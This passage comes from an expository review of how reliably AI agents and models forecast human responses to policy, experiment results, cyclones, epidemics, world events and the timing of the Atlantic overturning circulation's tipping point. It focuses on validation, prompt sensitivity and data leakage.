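The prompt combines the agent's persona and memories, the posts it can see, and a list of permitted actions, such as posting, replying or doing nothing. The model returns an action and, if needed, the text of a post.

The researcher also writes rules for who sees what. In Bin Tareaf's simulations, each agent is active in a given round with a fixed probability, and an active agent sees the posts with the highest scores:

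$$\text{score}=\left[w_1\left(1-\frac{|\text{reader's opinion}-\text{author's opinion}|}{6}\right)+w_2\times\text{popularity and recency}\right]\times\text{follow bonus}$$

The largest possible difference of opinion is 6, so the term multiplied by $w_1$ is 1 when reader and author agree completely and 0 when they are at opposite extremes. The follow bonus raises the score of authors the reader follows. A researcher who sets $w_1$ high fills the feed with like-minded authors, which could produce an echo chamber no matter what the agents are like.

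The agents influence one another by reading the posts from the previous round. After the last round, the software summarizes all the posts in a few numbers, such as the share of replies between agents with different politics. To test a policy, such as showing a misleading post to fewer people, the researcher runs the simulation with and without the policy and compares the numbers.

People use LLM agents to support three kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence. Showing that an agent can predict an individual's answers requires comparing its answers with that person's. Showing that agents can predict the average effect of a message requires a randomized experiment with real people. Showing that a simulated society can predict the response to a new policy requires data on how a real society responded, and those data must not have been used to build the simulation.

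### One person's answers

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents for 1,052 Americans from transcripts of two-hour interviews. The agents then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and the researchers compared these answers with the people's own. Since people don't always give the same answer twice, the researchers adjusted for this:

$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{\text{agent's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with their own earlier answers}}$$

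If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the agent matches 68%, the agent's relative accuracy is 85% (68 divided by 80), which is about what the study reported. The start-up Simile grew out of this work.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much of the survey the interviews had already covered. The survey is also well known, so the model may have seen its results in training.

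*Twin-2K-500* (2025) followed with a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. The researchers used the answers to build "digital twins", agents that each represent a specific person. The twins scored 72% on questions the researchers had held back, or 88% in relative terms. But they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the real people, and the researchers did not compare them with simpler agents.

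Peng and colleagues supplied that comparison. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job, and gave the twins the same questions. They published their plans in advance. They measured accuracy as:

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{|\text{person's answer}-\text{twin's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is 1 if the twins' answers rank people perfectly and 0 if they rank people no better than chance.

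| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An advertised accuracy of 75% is therefore weak evidence that an agent captures what distinguishes one person from another. Random answers score 63% on this measure, and nearly nine tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers remains when the model is given no information about the person. The extra answers did improve the ranking of people, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. Their main results used GPT-4.1, but the best correlation from any version they tried, including those with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, was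 0.23.

In a much larger test from the University of Hong Kong, *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) trained a small language model on 2.9 million survey records about household finances and tested it on 240,458 others. The model gave the right answer 74.6% of the time. Always giving the most common answer to each question scored 71.8%, which was better than all 13 of the other models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna at 62.1%. Several of these models beat that simple rule on a second score, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. In a smaller comparison, the trained model's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 69.6% when the researchers gave it another person's profile. So the model did learn something about individuals, but it was only 2.8 percentage points more accurate than always giving the most common answer.

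AI agents can match a group's average answer while being wrong about the individuals in it. Suppose a thousand digital twins, agents that each represent a real person, give answers with the same average as those people's own answers. If someone shuffles the twins' answers at random among the people, the average still matches, but the answer assigned to each person gives no information about that person. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* and found the problem in data from 12 behavioural studies, where twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about who differed from the average. Newer models and fuller personal histories improved some results, but did not reliably reduce the number of real people that researchers needed to ask.

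The averages can be wrong too. Across Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the twins' average answer was about as far from the true average as the average of ten real people would be. Adding more twins doesn't fix this, because they share a bias. For instance, the twins were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they were modeled on. They were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes.

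For drastic policies, the lack of variety in simulated answers may be the most dangerous fault. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and Smith reports that synthetic survey respondents make some opinions look nearly universal. A policy can fail because a small minority hides its animals, moves away or refuses to comply, and a simulation with too few such people will tend to underestimate that risk.

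### The average result of an experiment

Language models do better at predicting average effects. In a 2024 working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would, with and without the message or other treatment that each experiment tested, and subtracted:

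$$\text{predicted effect}=\text{average answer with the message}-\text{average answer without it}$$

The correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as good as the human forecasters the researchers compared it with.

*Nature* published a revised version in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for experiments that were not published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorised the results. In a second collection of 15 "megastudies", each comparing many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but about as high as those for pooled expert forecasts.

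This is good evidence that a language model can help choose between messages, but not that it can predict how large their effects will be. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with the real effects, even though each is twice as large. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were about double the real ones.

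Doubling the size of an effect can easily reverse a decision. If a campaign is worth its cost only when it raises vaccination by at least 3 points, a prediction of 4 points would support it even if the true effect were 2. An analyst could halve every prediction, but that correction comes from American survey experiments and might be wrong for a farm subsidy or a fishing ban. These experiments also mostly record what people say, and people who say they would accept a policy may still resist it.

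People tend to keep whichever option somebody has preselected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. In Peng and colleagues' study, the digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic textbook experiment, but not in one the researchers had newly designed. The researchers suspect that the twins were reproducing the published literature. The success with unpublished experiments shows that this can't be the whole explanation, but an unpublished experiment may still closely resemble many published ones. An untried policy could be more like the new default experiment.

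### Twelve million households that never meet

Few simulations have been compared with a real population's response to a policy. The Hong Kong project includes one such comparison, but its main simulation is of imaginary households. Li, Wang and colleagues created 500 million household personas from real survey data, each described by 36 facts about things like income, debt and family size. They used 12 million of these personas to simulate household borrowing.

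Each household wanted to make a purchase costing 20,000 yuan and could borrow up to that amount. The model chose whether the household would postpone the purchase, borrow half the cost or borrow all of it, and an accounting program worked out the household's cash and debt for the next 12 months. The researchers then repeated this with both amounts raised to 30,000 yuan. The 24 million choices took four hours on 14 computer chips. With the higher amounts, average spending rose by 2,887 yuan per household, and the share of households that defaulted on a loan rose by 1.7 percentage points.

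The simulation predicts the behavior of each of its 12 million simulated households separately, so they don't affect one another. If 12 million real households borrowed more, shops might raise prices and banks might tighten their terms. The simulation leaves out these responses and how they would change what the households did next.

Some of the predictions are hard to believe. The AI agents predicted that all 2,364,307 households headed by someone aged 65 or over would postpone the purchase, whatever the credit limit. The researchers recommend comparing this with older people's actual spending before using the age pattern to forecast demand.

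The language of the prompt also had a large effect. In a smaller test based on 207 survey records, raising the purchase cost and credit limit by half increased spending by 17,148 yuan with English prompts and by 1,194 yuan with Chinese prompts, even though the model and financial details were the same. The 12-million-household run used English. With so many households, its average of 2,887 yuan has almost no sampling error, but that precision is of little use if translating the prompt can change the result this much.

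Li, Wang and colleagues also tested their method on the income tax cut that China introduced in October 2018. They simulated the spending of 1,060 urban households from September to December, added two thirds of each household's yearly spending before the policy, and compared the total with what the household actually spent in 2018.

| Forecast | Average error (yuan) | Predicted effect of the tax cut on spending (yuan) |
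|---|---|---|
| Larger trained model | 51,312 | −904 |
| Spending stays as it was before the policy | 52,421 | 0 |
| Perfectly rational households | 53,128 | +250 |
| Medium trained model | 53,990 | +503 |
| Small model used for the 12 million households | 72,430 | −2,006 |

The best model's error was only 2% smaller than the error from assuming that nothing changed, and its average forecast was 20% too low. The small model did much worse than that assumption. The researchers say they have not ruled out that these households were in the data used to develop the models.

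The models disagreed about whether the tax cut would make people spend more or less. The tax cut gave the average household about 221 yuan over the period. The larger model predicted that households would respond by spending 904 yuan less, which is very implausible, yet it had the smallest error. This is possible because the error is in predicting total spending, which depends mostly on how rich a household is, and the tax cut was tiny by comparison. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the models can predict a policy's effect.

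### When the layout of a prompt changes the result

Once agents interact, small differences between them can grow. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) showed this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this standard game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

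The researchers told every agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, but wrote this as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. The agents played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each version 30 times. Changing the paragraph to a list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The same change moved cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2.

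A researcher who used only the paragraph would have concluded that self-interested agents almost always cooperate, while one who used the list would have concluded that they mostly betray each other. Checking the result only with DeepSeek wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Other changes mattered less. Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation, while changing the layout of the agents' memories had only small effects. The researchers could not have known this without testing each change.

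The team's longer study in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), measured how much the interaction itself contributes. In one version an agent played against simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. In the other, two LLM agents played each other. The researchers compared the effect of the layout in the two versions:

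$$\text{amplification}=\text{effect between two LLM agents}-\text{average effect against fixed programs}$$

Changing the paragraph to a list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against the programs, but by 75 points (from 98% to 23%) when two agents played each other. Interaction between agents thus increased the effect by 48 points for GPT-5.2, 46 for Claude and 29 for Gemini, but reduced it by 9 for DeepSeek. Tests of single agents therefore can't show how sensitive a whole simulated society will be to such a change.

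Both papers also simulate a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions about regulating AI. Over 15 rounds, agents post, repost, reply or stay silent, and the researchers measure whether they mostly interact with agents who share their views. In the May study, 46% of interactions were between like-minded agents in the least divided starting network, and 54% in two slightly more divided ones. A small difference in the starting network therefore changed the result from mostly mixed to mostly divided.

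Ye and colleagues don't count this as a fault, because real friendship networks differ too and a researcher should say which kind a conclusion applies to. They are more critical when a change that shouldn't matter affects the result. In the October study, when GPT-5.2's personas were rewritten from bullet points to prose, the agents took the same kind of action 99.7% of the time but directed their replies and reposts at the same target only 55% of the time. This lowered the network's assortativity, which measures how strongly like-minded agents cluster together, by 0.194. In May, moving from the least to the most divided starting network had changed it by 0.145. If a policy had an effect of that size, an official couldn't distinguish it from the effect of reformatting the personas.

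The two studies also disagree about which settings matter. In May, GPT-5.2's results changed when agents saw more posts but not when the researchers altered how often agents were active. In October, the reverse was true. The papers' different statistical methods may explain part of the discrepancy, but the disagreement is still a good reason not to assume that one check of a simulation can establish which settings affect its results.

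OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.2, and they may be more consistent. Somebody would have to repeat the tests to find out.

### Can the method be made sound?

Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg argue that validation is the central problem of these simulations and that more realistic agents don't solve it. In Ye and colleagues' summary of the argument, language models make agents behave more like people but bring new uncertainties, including cultural bias, random variation, sensitivity to prompts and the difficulty of seeing why a model produced an answer. Bin Tareaf adds that researchers often judge a simulation by how believable its conversations are rather than by comparing it with real behaviour.

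This criticism is persuasive because a model can easily give sensible reasons for unreliable choices. GPT-5.2 may well have given sensible reasons for cooperating under one layout and for defecting under the other. Someone reading either set would have found nothing wrong.

Several researchers think the method can be fixed. In *Social Science Moves In Silico*, a July 2025 Stanford HAI article, Jacy Reese Anthis, who has co-written a defence of LLM simulations as a research method, was optimistic that another year's work could lead to substantial improvements. The evidence since then is mixed. Predictions of average effects have held up well, but Wang and colleagues found in September 2026 that newer models still did not reliably make up for missing human data. They also tried correcting the twins with answers from a small number of real people. This reduced errors in the averages but often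 did not make the final estimate more precise.

Ye and colleagues propose robustness audits, which check whether a conclusion holds under reasonable changes in how the simulation was built. They argue that stronger claims need stronger audits. A researcher who uses a simulation to find ideas should at least show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, one random run or one model. Someone who claims to explain why a society divides into camps must also vary the agents' memories, the rules of interaction and the network. Claims about policy need the strictest audit, because officials may mistake a simulated effect for a reliable prediction.

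The TRAILS checklist has 13 kinds of change to test. Eight concern the design, such as the choice of model or the number of agents, and five concern presentation, such as the layout and order of instructions. Before running the tests, the researcher states the claim and decides what results would mean it holds up. Afterwards, the researcher classifies the claim as robust, limited to certain conditions, dependent on implementation, or inconclusive.

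Nobody can test every combination, so one suggestion is to start with the changes most likely to affect the claim. Some researchers already do this. Bin Tareaf, for example, varied seven features of the design, repeated the simulations with a second family of models, and gave every society a neutral topic to discuss as a control. One measure of polarisation failed to replicate across models, and results from the neutral topic showed that this was because the models differed in their general style of answering, not in how they handled politics.

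Ye and colleagues acknowledge that passing an audit doesn't make a simulation right. If all language models portray people as too rational, a conclusion could stay the same under every change of prompt and model and still be wrong. Audits are best at exposing bad simulations, which is useful because audits take only computer time and can be run before anyone collects data on humans.

Checking a simulation against reality also requires an outcome that people can count. Ben Recht, who is deeply sceptical of simulated respondents, distinguishes forecasts from measurements in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026). He sees nothing wrong with using a model to forecast an election, because the votes will eventually show whether the forecast was right. Measuring what the public "thinks" is harder, because there may be no result to check the simulation against. Advocates of policy simulations could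 apply this distinction by predicting, for instance, how many farmers will apply for a payment rather than how farmers feel about it.

### Policies without a precedent

None of these studies tests a drastic policy that nobody had tried before. The Chinese tax cut was a modest change to a familiar tax. The borrowing simulation concerns an imaginary purchase, and the games and social networks don't correspond to any real population. The lockdown simulation described earlier involves a drastic policy, but the researchers fitted and tested it on data from the same pandemic.

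Success at predicting the results of survey experiments is weak evidence that a model can predict how people will respond to an irreversible policy. Language models learn from what people have written, which includes far more about responses to adverts, taxes and default options than about how a community behaves after the government permanently closes its only industry. A model could reason from similar events, as a human expert would, and might do it well. But digital twins showed the default effect only in its textbook form, which suggests that a model may be better at reproducing well-known findings than at predicting how people behave.

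## How well does AI forecast ecosystems, climate, epidemics and world events?

AI now matches or beats the best older methods at several kinds of short-range forecast, such as where a cyclone will go, how many patients hospitals will admit over the next few weeks, and how events in the news will turn out over the next few months. Researchers can score thousands of these forecasts because the outcomes are known soon. Nobody has a comparable record of scored forecasts for ecosystems, climate tipping points or the long-term effects of a policy.

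### What an emulator learns

Weather models are the best-tested emulators. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European weather centre ECMWF produces by combining observations with a physical model. One emulator, FourCastNet, takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, *x*, and predicts the state six hours later. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make the average error as small as possible. In simplified form:

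$$\hat{x}_{t+6\text{h}}=f_\theta(x_t)\qquad\text{error}=\text{average of }(\hat{x}_{t+6\text{h}}-x_{t+6\text{h}})^2$$

The data from 1979 to 2015 contain about 54,000 examples, one for every six hours. To forecast five days ahead, the software runs the network 20 times, using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

A conventional weather model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Thunderstorms are too small for its grid, so modellers approximate them with simplified rules, which introduce errors. An AI emulator can learn the combined effect of thousands of storms from data, even if nobody knows how to write a good rule for it. It is also faster, so forecasters can simulate many more possible futures.

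But this kind of training puts little weight on rare events. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a network's error is five times as large inside cyclones as elsewhere, its average error is only 2% higher than if it predicted cyclones as accurately as other weather.

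For a storm stronger than any in the training examples, the data don't determine what the network should predict. A conventional model's equations still hold for such a storm, although the model's simplified rules may not.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether the AI weather model FourCastNet could forecast storms of a strength missing from its training data. They trained five versions on weather from 1979–2015. One version had all the data. Another had no examples containing a cyclone of Category 3, 4 or 5, the three highest categories on the hurricane scale, anywhere in the world. Others lacked such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

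All the versions forecast global weather about equally accurately. But the version trained without any major storms couldn't accurately forecast the Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. An official who looked only at the global score would not have noticed this failure.

The versions trained without major storms from one ocean did show some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from storms in other oceans. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same possibility for the 2024 rain in Dubai, which had no precedent in the region. An emulator may therefore be able to forecast conditions that are new to one place if its training data includes them elsewhere.

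Newer models forecast cyclone tracks much better. Chalumeau and colleagues, some of whom work for the insurer AXA, compared AI models with ECMWF's physical model on 178 cyclones. Each model produced about 50 possible tracks per storm, and the researchers measured how much probability these gave to the storm's true position. Google's FGN beat the physical model on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough usable tracks. But FGN and another AI model, GenCast, tended to underestimate the strongest winds at short and medium range, while the physical model's bias stayed below 10%. The spread of their forecasts was also poorly calibrated. The better tracks would help officials decide which towns to evacuate, but engineers would need to account for the wind errors when deciding how strong to make a roof.

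Better data may solve part of this problem, because ERA5 understates cyclone winds. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones was also trained on a worldwide database of past cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that, for storms from 2023 to 2025, the model predicted track, strength and size at least a day further ahead than the leading operational models with the same accuracy. It can also generate up to 1,000 possible futures instead of the usual 50, which helps with rare events. A storm with a 1-in-200 chance will usually be missing from 50 futures but will appear about five times in 1,000.

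Nobody removed the strongest storms from the newer models' training data, so these results don't overturn the storm-removal experiment. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* found that conventional models still did better on record-breaking events. In October 2026, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* still described it as an open question whether models can produce events more extreme than any in their training data.

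Long-range climate policy depends on whether AI can forecast conditions missing from its training data. A much warmer world would be new everywhere, so records from one ocean could not supply the examples missing from another. Modellers can train an emulator on a physical climate model's simulations of such a world, but the emulator then inherits that model's mistakes.

### Epidemic models written by AI

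Google's ERA, the system that writes and improves its own forecasting programs, has the most thoroughly examined record of any AI that builds scientific models. Its baseline was the CDC's combined forecast, a demanding standard that pools dozens of expert teams' predictions of COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 American states and territories for the current week and the next three.

Each forecast consists of a median and 11 ranges of different widths. The weighted interval score combines the error of the median with a score for each range:

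$$\text{interval score}=\text{width of range}+\frac{2}{\alpha}\times\text{distance of the outcome outside it}$$

Here α is the stated chance that the outcome will fall outside the range. Suppose a team gives an 80% chance that admissions will be between 100 and 200, so α is 0.2. If 150 people are admitted, the score is 100, the width of the range. If 230 are admitted, the score is 100 plus 10 times 30, or 400. Lower scores are better, and a team's score rises with wide ranges and rises much more with confident mistakes.

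Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that ERA had better data than its rivals in the test where it appeared to clearly beat the CDC, with an average of 26 against 29. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the number for the latest week can change a great deal afterwards. Aygün and colleagues gave ERA the corrected figures, while the human teams had to forecast from the first ones.

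Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the most recent figure later changed. A relative score of 1 means ERA and the CDC did equally well, and a lower score means ERA did better.

| Later change in the latest figure | ERA's score relative to the CDC's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 0.69 |

ERA had no advantage where the data hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of its overall lead. Bracher and Funk conclude that the leak explains virtually all of the 11% improvement. The middle rows leave a little room for doubt, because ERA was also 5–8% better where the revisions were fairly small. Rerunning ERA on the figures available each week would settle the matter more directly. Even so, ERA equaled the combined work of dozens of expert teams, which is impressive for an AI system.

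A later test avoided the problem. In the 2025–26 season, a revised version of the system submitted forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus, before anyone knew the outcomes. It pooled many AI-written models instead of choosing one. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system consistently matched or beat the CDC's combined forecasts, and Bracher and Funk say it topped the rankings for all three diseases. Google Research (2026) discloses that Nicholas Reich, who runs the public rankings for flu and COVID-19, is a consultant on the project. This is a conflict of interest, but a formula computes the scores from public data, so it is hard to see how he could have favoured Google.

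The live test is strong evidence that AI can write good models for forecasting an epidemic a few weeks ahead. But such a model doesn't need to represent the causes of the epidemic correctly. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that in the seasons when teams predicted flu-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic ones, which represent how a disease spreads. A statistical model can predict next week's hospital admissions from recent ones without estimating the effect of closing schools.

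Forecasting a whole season is also harder. In August 2025, the CDC's experts expected the combined winter peak of the three diseases to be within 20% of the previous year's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the combined peak was within that range, but the individual diseases did not follow the expected course. A health minister could have used the outlook to plan total hospital beds, but it would have been a poor guide to which vaccine to buy.

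### Why fisheries and wildlife are harder

Published tests of AI-written models of fisheries or wild populations are hard to find. The closest recent work seems to be *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025), which adds language models to simulations of people and nature. That is different from testing an AI-written stock assessment's forecasts against later surveys.

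A system like ERA improves a program by repeatedly scoring it against outcomes, so it needs many outcomes. One season of COVID-19 forecasts supplied 1,430 combinations of place and week. A fish stock usually gets one new assessment a year, so collecting that many results for a single stock would take 1,430 years. Researchers could pool hundreds of stocks, but a model that works for fast-breeding anchovies may not work for cod.

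The outcome is also uncertain because nobody can count the fish. If an AI had forecast 400,000 tonnes of northern cod for 2024, its score would have depended on which official assessment the researchers used. A search that rewards programs for matching the official estimates could also produce programs that merely imitate the official model.

Trawl surveys would provide a better test, because a program could predict the catch at particular places next autumn. As with the herd, though, success would be only weak evidence that the program could predict accurately if there were far fewer fish.

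### Why tests on past events flatter language models

The corrected hospital figures are an example of leakage, in which information from after the forecast date gets into a test. Language models are especially prone to leakage because they are trained on so much text. If someone asks a model trained on text from 2025 to "forecast" the 2024 US election, it may repeat the result from its training data.

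Researchers can test a model on events that happened after its training data end, but the model may still find clues to the outcome if it is allowed to search the web. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, describes a search that was supposed to return only material from before the event. It returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened in Washington on 6 January 2021. The article didn't reveal the outcome, but its place in the results hinted at it.

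The choice of questions can also leak information. Suppose a company shuts down at the end of 2024, and a researcher later writes test questions from 2025 news articles. Few of those articles will be about the company, so few of the questions will be either. But in 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have faced many questions about how the company would do in 2025. A model that assumes every company in the test survived will therefore score better than it would have in real life.

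These problems affect some of the boldest claims about AI forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from the forecasting platform Metaculus, notes that the papers claiming language models beat the best human forecasters relied on questions that had already been resolved. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes measuring the leakage and adjusting the scores, but this can only correct for leaks that researchers know how to measure.

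The safest way to test an AI's forecasts is to ask it about future events and wait for the outcomes. The wait is a few months for an election but 20 years for the effects of closing a fishery. Anyone who wants evidence about long-range forecasts today therefore has to test the AI on past events, where leakage is hardest to rule out.

### AI against skilled human forecasters

Researchers often measure forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. For a forecast of 80%:

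- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The final score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a version of this score adjusted for question difficulty. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some questions, such as whether a share price will rise, come from databases, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

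The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters still led in October 2025, with a score of 0.081. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and asks several models for a forecast. Another language model then examines their reasoning and gives the final probability.

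Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself says its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The market comparison also uses few human forecasts. *The copier line* counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, compared with 521 questions from databases.

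Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the markets. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Copying a good market is a sensible way to win a tournament, but it won't help an official predict the effects of a new fishing ban, because there is usually no market on that question.

Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in summer 2026.

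AI is therefore about as good as very skilled people at this kind of question, but the questions cover a short period. According to Metaculus, all 297 questions in the spring 2026 tournament concerned events between January and May.

Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters also underestimate AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one in November. One unlikely event proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that good forecasters can go wrong when the past is a poor guide to the future.

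### Can anyone date a tipping point?

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves into a different state, often one that is hard to leave. The most disputed example is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. If it collapsed, much of northern Europe would become far colder. It has not collapsed since people began keeping weather records, so nobody can check a forecast of a collapse against an observed one.

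Researchers look instead for "critical slowing down". A system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so each year's value depends more on the last one. A simple equation for the disturbance, *x*, shows this:

$$x_{t+1}=\varphi x_t+\text{noise}\qquad\text{variance of }x=\frac{\text{variance of noise}}{1-\varphi^2}$$

If φ is 0.5, half of a disturbance remains after a year. If φ rises to 0.9, nine tenths remains, and the variance is about four times as large. When φ reaches 1, the system no longer recovers. An analyst can estimate φ at different times and extend the trend to estimate when φ would reach 1.

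*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) used this idea to estimate a collapse around the middle of this century. Direct measurements of the current cover less than three decades, so the researchers used about 150 years of sea surface temperatures instead. They describe the conditions for an early warning as only "marginally fulfilled" by this record. In *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2024), Panahi, Kong and colleagues put a potential collapse between 2040 and 2065. They point out that this agrees with earlier work, but the agreement is weak support if the studies depend on similar indirect records.

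A small example shows why the date is so uncertain. Suppose 150 yearly values give a φ of 0.6 in the first half and 0.7 in the second. A straight line through these estimates reaches 1 about 190 years after the record ends. But with 75 values in each half, the rise of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.12. The data are therefore also compatible with true values of 0.55 and 0.75, which would put the date less than 60 years after the record ends, and with no rise at all, in which case there would be no collapse to predict. Published studies use more careful statistics, but they also have to extend a weak trend a long way.

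Critics doubt that the trend is a warning. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), an evidence review that researchers prepared with help from AI, summarises their argument that "red noise" can produce the same signals. In red noise, each random value resembles the one before, so long swings occur by chance. A change in outside influences on the current could also raise φ without bringing a tipping point closer.

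On the other side, *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) argues that observations and climate models now both indicate that a tipping point is approaching. This is a better argument than a trend in one temperature record, but it supports the claim that the threshold is getting closer more than it supports any particular date.

Simulations give another reason to distrust the dates. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) examined 50,000 simulated records that ended in collapse. Two hundred years before the collapse, the standard warning signs couldn't distinguish these records from ones without a collapse, and the strength of the current gave little indication until shortly before the tipping point. Oceanographers have only one real record. As *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation* (2025) notes,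 the Earth's history is one realisation of a chaotic system, so nobody can rerun it to see how often the same conditions lead to a collapse.

A system may also collapse long after it passes the threshold, up to 1,300 years later in simulations cited by the AI-assisted review. The review therefore assigns low confidence to any date, but medium confidence to the claim that the risk of crossing a tipping point rises faster and faster as total emissions grow.

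The critics have the better case about the date, but they haven't shown that the current is safe. A government can reduce emissions without knowing what year it would collapse. But we don't yet have the evidence to justify a drastic measure that makes sense only if the collapse comes in the 2050s.

Deep learning could improve the warnings by finding patterns that the standard signs miss. But it would have to learn from simulated collapses, so its accuracy in the real ocean would depend on how closely those collapses resemble a real one.

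### From good forecasts to the effects of a policy

Most of the successful forecasts above concern what will happen, and language models have been worse at predicting what would happen under a given condition. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins an election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

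A correct conditional forecast can also mislead, for the same reason the hay records misled the wildlife agency. Voters may elect the opposition because the economy is already doing badly, in which case an opposition victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. An AI could try to allow for this by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

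The institute is trying to test causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can measure what the decision caused. This is a good way to test whether AI can distinguish causes from coincidences, but the game's rules are fixed and known, so a good result would be weaker evidence that AI can make forecasts about a fishery where nobody is sure why the fish are dying.

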